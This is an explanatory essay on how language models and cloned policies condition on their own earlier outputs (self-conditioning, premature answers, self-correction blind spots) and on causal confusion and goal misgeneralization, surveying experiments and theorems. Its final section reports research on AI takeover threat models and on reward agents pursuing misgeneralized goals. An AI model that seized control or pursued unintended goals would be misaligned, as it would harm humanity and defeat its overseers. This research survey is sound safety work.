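Researchers can separate the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of a long input by editing the record of its earlier turns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, which has 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

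The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier mistakes didn't automatically lower the score. When the history had no errors, any loss of accuracy had to come from the length of the input, and the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, had almost no such loss. But as the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in all the models without a reasoning stage, whatever their size, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

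Self-conditioning resembles self-delusion, but the task has no hidden information. The dictionary, the words and the previous total are all in the input, so earlier answers can't reveal anything more about the correct sum. The researchers suggest instead that the model drifts towards "a personality that makes errors". A page of wrong sums in the training data probably comes from a careless author, who will probably get the next sum wrong too.

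This careless-author account only partly competes with the self-delusion account. Both use the term P(x₂ | θ, x₁), but here θ is the writer's competence rather than a fact about the world. In both, the model treats its own words as evidence about a human writer who isn't there. After calling Maxwell the author, a model that infers a knowledgeable writer should keep naming Maxwell, while one that infers a careless writer should make new mistakes about other things. Sinha's measure counts only new mistakes, so the results favor the careless-author account.

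The researchers also raise an even simpler possibility. Language models learn from examples in their input, and a history of wrong answers is a set of bad examples. Presenting the same wrong sums as someone else's work could test whether it matters that the answers are the model's own.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer didn't show self-conditioning. With this reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when the history contained errors, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning, and asking them to check their answers didn't fully remove it. Deleting the earlier history helped.

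A model's own record can also do less damage when each step is easy, because the model makes fewer mistakes that it could then learn from. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to write down a counter and add one to it at every step, and the counter stayed accurate where Sinha's running total had failed. The paper attributes the difference to the two-digit addition and the lookup that the running total requires.

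### Answers given too early

Conversations leave more room for hidden information, because the user often knows things the model hasn't yet heard. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then mention that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, and finally add that some melt. Across six kinds of task and 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

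The pieces themselves did not cause the drop in performance, since models that received all of them as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The researchers also tested two models with information repeated during the conversation. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
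| As a list of pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last row is the most useful for this question. Its final message contains everything in the list, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than with the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower. The only difference is the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own attempts at an answer.

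Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose complete solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those solutions too much. People who write out a full solution have usually read the full problem. If a model treats its own early solution as if it were written with that knowledge, details it invented look like details the user specified. The researchers similarly report that long replies blur the line between the user's requirements and the model's assumptions. They use this to explain why the two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

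*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the math part of this test but showed the model only the user's messages, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the problems the model now got right, it had invented a detail when it could see its earlier replies and carried that detail through several turns to a wrong answer. This is good evidence that the replies cause some of the drop in accuracy.

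The team also had GPT-5.2 write new replies at 729 points in 150 recorded conversations between people and chatbots. Another model classified 14.3% of these replies as carrying over something harmful from earlier replies. In one example from the paper, a user asked for code to analyze data with one method and later with a different one, but the new code kept a setting that suited only the first.

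In the most common type, with 39 cases, the model kept following an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or asked for something new. This resembles the fast-food dialogue, in which the assistant returns to cheeseburgers after every correction. These cases may not all be self-delusion, because a model could also ignore a correction that it misunderstood.

To test whether long input caused the harmful carryover, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in 96 of the affected cases with unrelated text of equal length. The carryover disappeared in every case. This shows that long input alone didn't produce what the judge had flagged, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in its input. In one of the new replies, the model apologized for the meaningless text in "my earlier replies", though it hadn't written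 that text.

### The same words from someone else

A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes only who the model is told wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes experiments in which a model answered a question and later had the chance to change its answer. The model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. In a follow-up, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which wasn't a significant difference. So seeing the first answer made the model more likely to keep it only when the model took that answer to be its own.

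*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) made a similar comparison with errors. Models often failed to correct a mistake in their own output but corrected the identical mistake when it came from outside. The "blind spot" score, which measures how much less often a model corrects an error when it is the model's own, averaged 64.5%. As *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes, this average covers 14 open-source models without a reasoning stage, so it may not apply to current leading models.

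The models in these results distinguish their own words from other people's and give their own more weight. This doesn't quite match the simplest description of self-delusion, in which a model can't tell the two apart. The theory can account for the difference if θ belongs to a particular writer. In ordinary text, a writer's earlier statements reveal what that writer knows and believes, so they predict the writer's next statement better than someone else's statements would. A model that continues its own side of a conversation may therefore treat its earlier text as the same writer's and rely on it especially heavily.

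*Self-Correction Bench* gives a different explanation. Writers usually fix their mistakes before publishing, so training data rarely shows someone making an error and then correcting it. On this view, the model hasn't learned that a correction can follow an error, and it has no false belief about its earlier statement. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which shows that the models could correct themselves. But "Wait" also signals that the writer has noticed a problem, so it would help a self-deluded model too.

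### One sentence in an agent's reasoning

An agent that reasons before acting generates a long text for each decision. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this text affects the action. The model gpt-oss-20b navigated a small grid, where it needed a key to open the door blocking its way to a goal. At every step, the model saw the full grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions.

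The researchers estimated two things from the network's internal activations and its choices: a probability q(s) for each possible state s of the game, and a value g for each state the agent could reach. The belief-action gap is

max over a′ of E[g(next state after a′)] − E[g(next state after a)],

where a is the action taken and the averages E use the probabilities q. It measures how much value the agent gave up by its own estimated lights. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimated probabilities became more spread out. The figures are rough, because the value estimates after reasoning predicted only 45.2% of new actions, where random guessing would get 25%.

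Other evidence doesn't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way. The team also forced the model to choose an action at many points in its reasoning. In the decisions where they also questioned it about the grid, its preferred action changed 682 times, but its answers about the grid went from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of those cases.

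To find out what does change the model's preference, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and added one sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. They grouped the interruptions by the probability the model gave at that point to the action it would eventually take.

| Probability of the eventual action | Switched to the inserted choice |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
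| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption itself had little effect. Firmer preferences changed less often, as one would expect if the model treated a sentence favouring its second choice as evidence. If such a sentence shifted the odds by a factor of 20, it would overturn a preference of 90%, where the odds are 9 to 1, but not one of 99%, where they are 99 to 1. Part of the correlation between firmness and switching reflects timing, since preferences are firmer later in the reasoning. After the researchers allowed for this, the correlation shrank from −0.421 to −0.175.

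The model had done no work to support the inserted conclusion. In ordinary reasoning, a statement that one option is correct usually follows such work, and the model acted as though the work existed. This resembles self-delusion, except that the whole grid was visible and the missing information was the result of a calculation. A model that follows any instruction in its input would also switch. Putting the same sentence in the user's message would help distinguish these explanations.

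### Teaching a model that it was guessing

Chat systems put a marker before each turn to show whether it is the user's or the model's, which comes close to the separation Ortega and colleagues advised. But the model learns what a marker means from the text that follows it in training. If knowledgeable people wrote the example replies, the assistant's marker signals a knowledgeable author and makes a guess that follows it look even more trustworthy. The marker can reduce self-delusion only if the training data also includes the model's own guesses after that marker, followed by what turned out to be true.

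Hiding the model's earlier words from it is a less demanding alternative. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its work in a new session, so that the work arrives as outside input, but the paper doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the whole conversation. But a summary can preserve a false claim, and some requests refer to an earlier reply that the model must see in full.

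Training a model on its own outputs addresses the cause of self-delusion if the correct answers come from a source other than the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding generated text to the training data will confirm the model's delusions. For example, a model that has written "Maxwell" many times will train on more text naming Maxwell. Retraining removed most of the padlock model's delusion because its games recorded whether the lock really opened. In the research paper example, someone would have to check who wrote the paper and mark the model's answer wrong.

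Douglas and colleagues thought the usual training of assistants already does some of this, but Esanu is less hopeful. In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, writing about models of the GPT-3.5 generation, she argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and running on the model's own, but doesn't address the confounding behind self-delusion. Who is right depends on what the people giving feedback know. If they check the facts, the model learns that its own confident statements are often wrong, but if they reward whatever sounds plausible, it continues to treat a false "Maxwell" as reliable.

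Experiments on reasoning models suggest that such training helps in only some situations. It may have eliminated self-conditioning in Sinha's sums, where the model could recalculate each step from information it already had. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, the model answered before it had the necessary information, and reasoning models got lost as badly as other models. A likely remedy is training on whole conversations in which the facts emerge gradually, and Huang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning over several turns for this reason.

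A better-informed teacher can also provide the truth. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) trained a small language model, Llama3-8B, to play text-based household games, shop on a simulated website and write computer commands. This student first learned to imitate demonstrations and then acted on its own. When it failed, the larger model GPT-4o reviewed the record and supplied better reasoning and actions. GPT-4o had access to information that the student lacked, such as the location of a mug. The student trained on these corrections and tried again.

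The student's success rate rose from 65.7% to 91.8% on new household games, from 29.4% to 61.8% on the shopping site, and from 60.3% to 71.8% on the computer commands. GPT-4o, playing the household games without the hidden information, also achieved 65.7%. The method resembles counterfactual teaching because an informed expert responds to histories that the student produced. As with DAgger, the gains don't measure how much self-delusion the student had.

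The teacher had to use its hidden information without revealing it. If the mug was in a cabinet, the teacher was supposed to recommend checking the places where mugs are often found. Choudhury and Sodhi compared teachers that relied on the hidden information to different degrees. The student's success rate was 73.1% with a teacher that used very little of it and 91% with a balanced one. With the teacher that relied on it most, the rate fell to 5.22%, far below the clone's starting point. Walking straight to the right cabinet works for someone who knows where the mug is, but a student that copies this learns to head for a cabinet without learning how to search.

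## Whether cloned policies pursue outcomes or track correlations

A student that walks straight to a cabinet because its teacher did so appears to be seeking the mug inside. Whether it is depends on what it would do if walking to the cabinet no longer led to a mug. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses this kind of question to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In this sense, a policy pursues an outcome if the policy would change when the outcome required different actions.

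### Changing what actions do

Performance alone can't show whether something pursues an outcome. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may stop the water perfectly, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In the main example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it sets off to the left. If the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that pursues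 cheese would then learn to set off to the left, while one with only a habit of turning right would keep turning right.

The definition requires that the system can find out about the change, as the mouse can over repeated trials, and that its reaction depends on its actions having effects. If the mouse's steps no longer influenced where it ended up, moving the cheese should no longer influence its steps. The second condition rules out a toy that turns towards the smell of cheese even when its wheels are off the ground.

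Suppose someone swaps the brake and accelerator pedals in the car that has a brake light on its dashboard. A human driver would notice within seconds and brake with the other pedal. The clone that sees the dashboard would keep pressing the old brake pedal whenever the light was on. The clone that can't see the dashboard, which drove well before the swap, would also keep pressing the old brake pedal when a pedestrian appeared. Both clones fail, so the test doesn't identify which one is confused.

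Kenton and colleagues accept that most trained policies, including those that learned from reward, are not agents on their own, because a policy is frozen once training ends and can't adapt. They compare it to a thermostat, which would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. In the same way, a policy together with its training process can be an agent.

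A policy with memory is a harder case because it can adapt during an episode while its weights stay the same. In the five-armed bandit, the interventional player comes to favor whichever arm pays best, so it passes the test within this range of changes. The deluded player, at settings where its delusion sustains itself, can stay on an early choice regardless of which arm pays best. The test therefore does separate a faulty clone from a sound one here. But even the sound clone doesn't simply maximize reward, because it pulls the best arm only 60% of the time, as the expert did.

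### Ignoring failures or misreading them

The simplest reading of these failures is that clones track correlations. In a case that Swamy and colleagues plot, the bandit player keeps pulling one arm despite 2,000 steps of feedback that it is the wrong one. The car brakes in response to a light that its own braking switched on. Both policies continue a pattern from the recordings after it has stopped serving any purpose. On this reading, the clone copied the expert's actions without acquiring the aim that produced them.

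But a system can also fail the test because it never learned what its actions do. A mouse with wrong information about the ice will set off in the wrong direction, but it is still trying to get the cheese. This suggests a rival reading of self-delusion, in which the clone acts sensibly on a false belief. Douglas and colleagues describe a deluded model similarly, as seeming to act on observations it never made. Their stock trader's clone predicts a profit whether it buys or sells, and either trade would be a good one if that prediction were true.

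Swamy and colleagues' formulas for the bandit support this rival reading. The deluded player and the interventional player both choose as the expert would, given their beliefs about which arm is best. They differ only in how they form those beliefs.

The deluded player counts each failure as evidence against the arm, but it counts its own choice of the arm as stronger evidence in the arm's favor. With the original numbers, ten failures in a row turn even odds into 1,024 to 1 in the arm's favor. This all follows from the false premise that someone who knew the best arm was choosing. A gambler who wrongly thought that a friend with inside knowledge was guiding his choices could reason the same way and lose as much.

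One objection is that it's too easy to find a belief that makes behavior look sensible. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that anyone whose choices obey certain rules acts as if maximizing some utility under some set of beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) discuss this theorem in *General agents contain world models* and point out that one may be able to assign such beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts at random. So a belief should explain something besides the behavior that led us to propose it. The program in the simulations by Swamy and colleagues calculates a belief, so the belief is certainly there. We can only infer one in the network that Vuorio and colleagues trained on the same bandit, but the inference is fairly good because the network's choices closely tracked the exact calculation.

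A false belief explains the brake-light car much less well than it explains the bandit. A driver who believed that a lit lamp means danger would still brake for a pedestrian in plain view, so we would also have to suppose that the car doesn't believe the pedestrian is there. It is simpler to say that the lamp controls the brake. The bandit seems to act on a false belief and the car out of habit, though I would not extend this distinction to every case of delusion and confusion.

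### Telling a belief from a habit

Three kinds of observation could separate the readings in the bandit.

| Observation | If the clone has a false belief | If the clone repeats a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Someone shows the clone which arm is best | It switches | It keeps pulling the same arm |
| A different arm is the best one in the next episode, and feedback is reliable | It finds that arm | It settles on an arm without regard to feedback |
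| The clone predicts the result of its next pull | It expects a reward 75% of the time | It expects the 25% that it has been getting, and pulls anyway |

For the first test, the clone's training data must include announcements of the best arm, because the clone can't interpret a kind of announcement it has never seen. One could display the best arm partway through some of the expert's recordings and train the clone on them, then let it lock onto a wrong arm and display the best one.

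Results on the reliability of feedback give some support to the belief reading. Vuorio and colleagues trained a running robot that did well until they made its speed signal random 20% of the time. A clone reasoning soundly from the false premise would go wrong at about that kind of point, when its own actions start to outweigh its observations. However, someone who favors the correlation reading could reply that training merely weighted each cue by how well it predicted the actions in the recordings.

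Moving an object changes which movement will reach it, so robot experiments provide evidence about how policies respond when the effects of their actions change. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, even π0.5 usually reached for the object's old position, although its attention followed the object to the new one. An error in locating the object would not explain this well. The network apparently had the right information, but a shortcut often controlled the arm anyway.

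Stated predictions give mixed support to the belief reading. The padlock model from Douglas and colleagues was overconfident that the lock would open, as that reading requires. But after retraining corrected most of this overconfidence, the model opened barely more locks. Similarly, the language model in the grid game sometimes reported a wall correctly and then walked into it.

A sequence model's loss scores its predictions of actions and observations separately, and no term requires the actions to make sense given the predicted observations, so the two can be inconsistent. They fit together in the recordings because the expert acted on what the expert knew. A clone may reproduce that fit in familiar situations but lose it elsewhere, so whether it "really" has a belief may not have a single answer for the whole network.

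### One loss, different policies

Behavior cloning can produce a policy that does more than track correlations, even though it scores only the prediction of the expert's actions. In the bandit example, the clone keeps repeating its early choice when an informed expert made the pulls in the history, but explores and converges when the learner or another uninformed player made them. The loss is the same in both cases and doesn't include reward. The behavior depends on whether past actions or past results better predict the expert's next choice. When results are the better predictor, the network has to respond to them to predict well.

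In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert that runs experiments. Each episode has five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what happens to the others. It is then told to maximize one of them, and works out from its experiments which variable to set and to what value.

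In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D was the strongest influence on E, and the clone's task was to maximize E. The clone had to discover this influence through its own experiments and then use it. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or following the correlations between variables.

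In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The clone learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations missing from its training. These clones come close to passing Kenton and colleagues' test. When the effects of their actions change between episodes, they detect the change and act differently, even though their weights are frozen and they learned only by imitation.

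The clones that Lampinen and colleagues trained avoid self-delusion because the expert they imitate had no information hidden from them. The expert began each episode without knowing the causal links, so its choice of experiments couldn't depend on them, and its later choices depended on results that the clone could also see. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as a complement to that of Ortega and colleagues, who had concluded that one can't in general train an agent to avoid self-delusion using demonstrations alone. The two results are compatible because Ortega and colleagues considered experts who know more than the clone.

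Verbal explanations helped with more complex tasks. In one, objects differed in color, shape and texture, and the agent had to find out which of these determined the reward. When the rewarded object stood out in all three ways, it was impossible to tell from the recordings which one mattered. Clones that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply the experimental strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in its four examples. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

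These worlds were all small, and the agents' inputs and actions matched them exactly. The team warns that confounding remains a problem for passive learners and expects active training to produce more robust strategies. Still, the results rule out the general claim that imitation can teach only correlations.

### Reward doesn't guarantee the right aim

Agents trained on reward learn misleading cues too. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran skillfully to the end of the level and often missed the coin. Training had rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, but running to the end had always earned the same reward.

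Such an agent can still collect many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested letting the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

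This failure resembles the brake light example, and the remedy is similar. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. Causal confusion is therefore not unique to imitation, since agents trained on reward can also settle on whatever cue works throughout the training data.

Self-delusion distinguishes cloned policies from reward-trained ones, because an agent that learns from its own trials has no informed expert's actions to mistake for its own. Kenton and colleagues suggest including the training process in the comparison, which reveals another difference. If someone changed what the jump button does, repeating the reward training would produce a different policy, but repeating behavior cloning on the old recordings would produce the same clone. The clone would change only if the expert adapted to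 the altered game and made new recordings.

In cloning, the expert chooses actions based on what they lead to, and the clone copies those actions without having that knowledge. This may be enough in familiar situations, but the clone fails where it would also need the expert's reasons.

### What a capable policy must have learned

Two theorems describe what a policy must contain if it succeeds under a wide range of conditions. The first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent's regret, which is how much expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret stays small under a large set of changes to the environment, the agent's policy must encode an approximate causal model of that environment. The model's errors shrink towards zero as the regret does.

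The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a program might label patients as ill or healthy and score a point for each correct label. Everyone in a ward has had a treatment, and we want to use the program's labels to infer what it encodes about the treatment's effect. Let r be the share of these patients that the program estimates are still ill. It labels them all healthy, so r is below one half. We then replace a share q of the patients with people known to be ill and tell the program we have done so. Its estimate of the share who are ill becomes q + (1 − q)r. If the program switches its label when q reaches 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, which gives r = 0.2.

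The theorem covers tasks like this one, where the decision doesn't influence the facts that determine its score. Driving decisions do influence those facts, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. They also make the strong assumption that the agent is robust to changes in every variable of the environment.

The theorem shows that robustness requires a causal model, so no training method can make a clone robust if its training data fit more than one such model. For example, the recordings of prize-or-frog fit both the original game and the version with the host, so a clone trained only on them isn't guaranteed to predict correctly in both, however large it is.

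Richens and colleagues proved the second theorem, about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. Each goal can consist of a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent needs to achieve every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to a given next state, then one can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

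√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an action succeeds half the time, an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps must encode that probability to within 0.10, and an agent half as successful must still encode it to within about 0.14. The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infer from its first action which one is more achievable.

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals extend only to the next step, because such an agent can act optimally even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. This exception depends on which goals a policy can achieve, not on how it was trained, so it doesn't apply to a clone merely because the clone learned to predict one action at a time. A clone that could achieve many long-horizon goals would have to encode the consequences of actions, even though its training loss didn't measure them.

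A policy that fails may still have a model, either an incomplete one or one that it uses badly, and neither theorem rules this out. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The confused driving policy may similarly encode a good deal about steering and traffic, even if it misinterprets the brake light. The theorem for general agents also assumes that the agent observes everything, which excludes the hidden variables behind self-delusion. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly observed environments.

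A cloned policy's success doesn't show that it pursues outcomes either, because it can contain a model of its environment without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. The agent needs to know this only when the environment changes. A policy can therefore pursue outcomes and be causally confused at the same time.

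### What follows for safety

If clones are bad at pursuing outcomes, that could be a reason to worry about them or to trust them. In *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, Kirk and Krueger argue for worry, because training ever larger models on fixed data won't cure causal confusion, and a model's own actions will then take it into the situations where the confusion matters.

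Kirk and Krueger give the example of a model that sees people's clothes and purchases but not the weather. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 25% of the time when it isn't. In a place where 80% of shorts-wearing happens in the sun, people in shorts buy ice cream 77% of the time, but where only 20% does, they buy it 38% of the time. A model trained equally on both places without knowing which is which would learn a rate of about 58%, which is wrong in each. If it then tried to sell ice cream by recommending shorts, sales would not rise. Kirk and Krueger think a confused model might also competently pursue the wrong changes, and that a model could quickly become much more capable if it suddenly lost its confusion.

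Commenters objected that models are trained on a great deal of text about causes and effects, so they could learn that wearing shorts doesn't cause ice cream sales, much as most people learn science from books. They added that models could also infer an unseen common cause such as the weather. One commenter suggested that misleading correlations compress the data less well than the true causal structure, so larger models would discard them. The post's defenders doubted that such learning would be robust, and argued that a model can't confirm which hidden cause is the right one without experiments or labels showing where the data came from. One defender wanted to see a demonstration that models can absorb knowledge stated in words and use it. The clones that Lampinen and colleagues trained with explanations are a small demonstration of this.

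Kirk and Krueger thought that, of their three hopes for scaling, high competence was the least threatened by causal confusion. Language models have become far more capable since that exchange, so causal confusion hasn't prevented high competence. But developers usually train these models further on the models' own outputs, so their success doesn't show what training on fixed data alone can achieve.

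*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans very likely wouldn't gain total control over humanity and then accept its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept humanity's extinction if they did, so a program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human.

Krueger had argued that "accomplish this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish this as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first and behave dangerously. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data. People don't seize every available resource, as an optimal agent would, and a model that treated them as human in most contexts and optimal in a few would be needlessly complicated. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument, that a model able to simulate human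 planning would contain a planner that takes over. Cohen and Hutter respond that predicting people requires only human planning, and that a plan computed inside the model has no effect until something carries it out.

Both failures bear on the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. Causal confusion is the smaller problem, because the brake-light rule makes errors on the recordings, and a better predictor with broader data would drop it. Self-delusion is a bigger problem. Training pushes a clone to be indistinguishable from the expert on the expert's histories, but even a perfect predictor of those histories can act quite unlike the expert once its own actions fill the history. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) offers a guarantee for the imitator's own runs, bounding the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator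 in charge throughout. But the imitator in that paper can ask the demonstrator for help, which ordinary behavior cloning doesn't allow.

These gaps don't by themselves make imitation dangerous. The deluded and confused clones in the experiments repeated themselves, guessed badly or crashed, and none became better than its expert at achieving goals. Such failures can cause harm when a clone drives a car, but they are very different from gaining control over humanity.

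Douglas and colleagues point out that this could easily change. They regard self-delusion and predictor-policy incoherence as limits on the agents that can be made from a predictive model, and they prove that retraining the model on its own actions and their real results removes those limits. The retrained policy also meets the condition that cloning fails under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it changes when the effects of its own actions change, without relying on an expert to adapt first.

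The argument from Cohen and Hutter covers only pure imitators, so it no longer applies once developers train the model on reward. Developers often try to keep some of the protection by penalizing the model for straying from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail when the imitator is a predictive model, even if the person it imitates would never have behaved badly.
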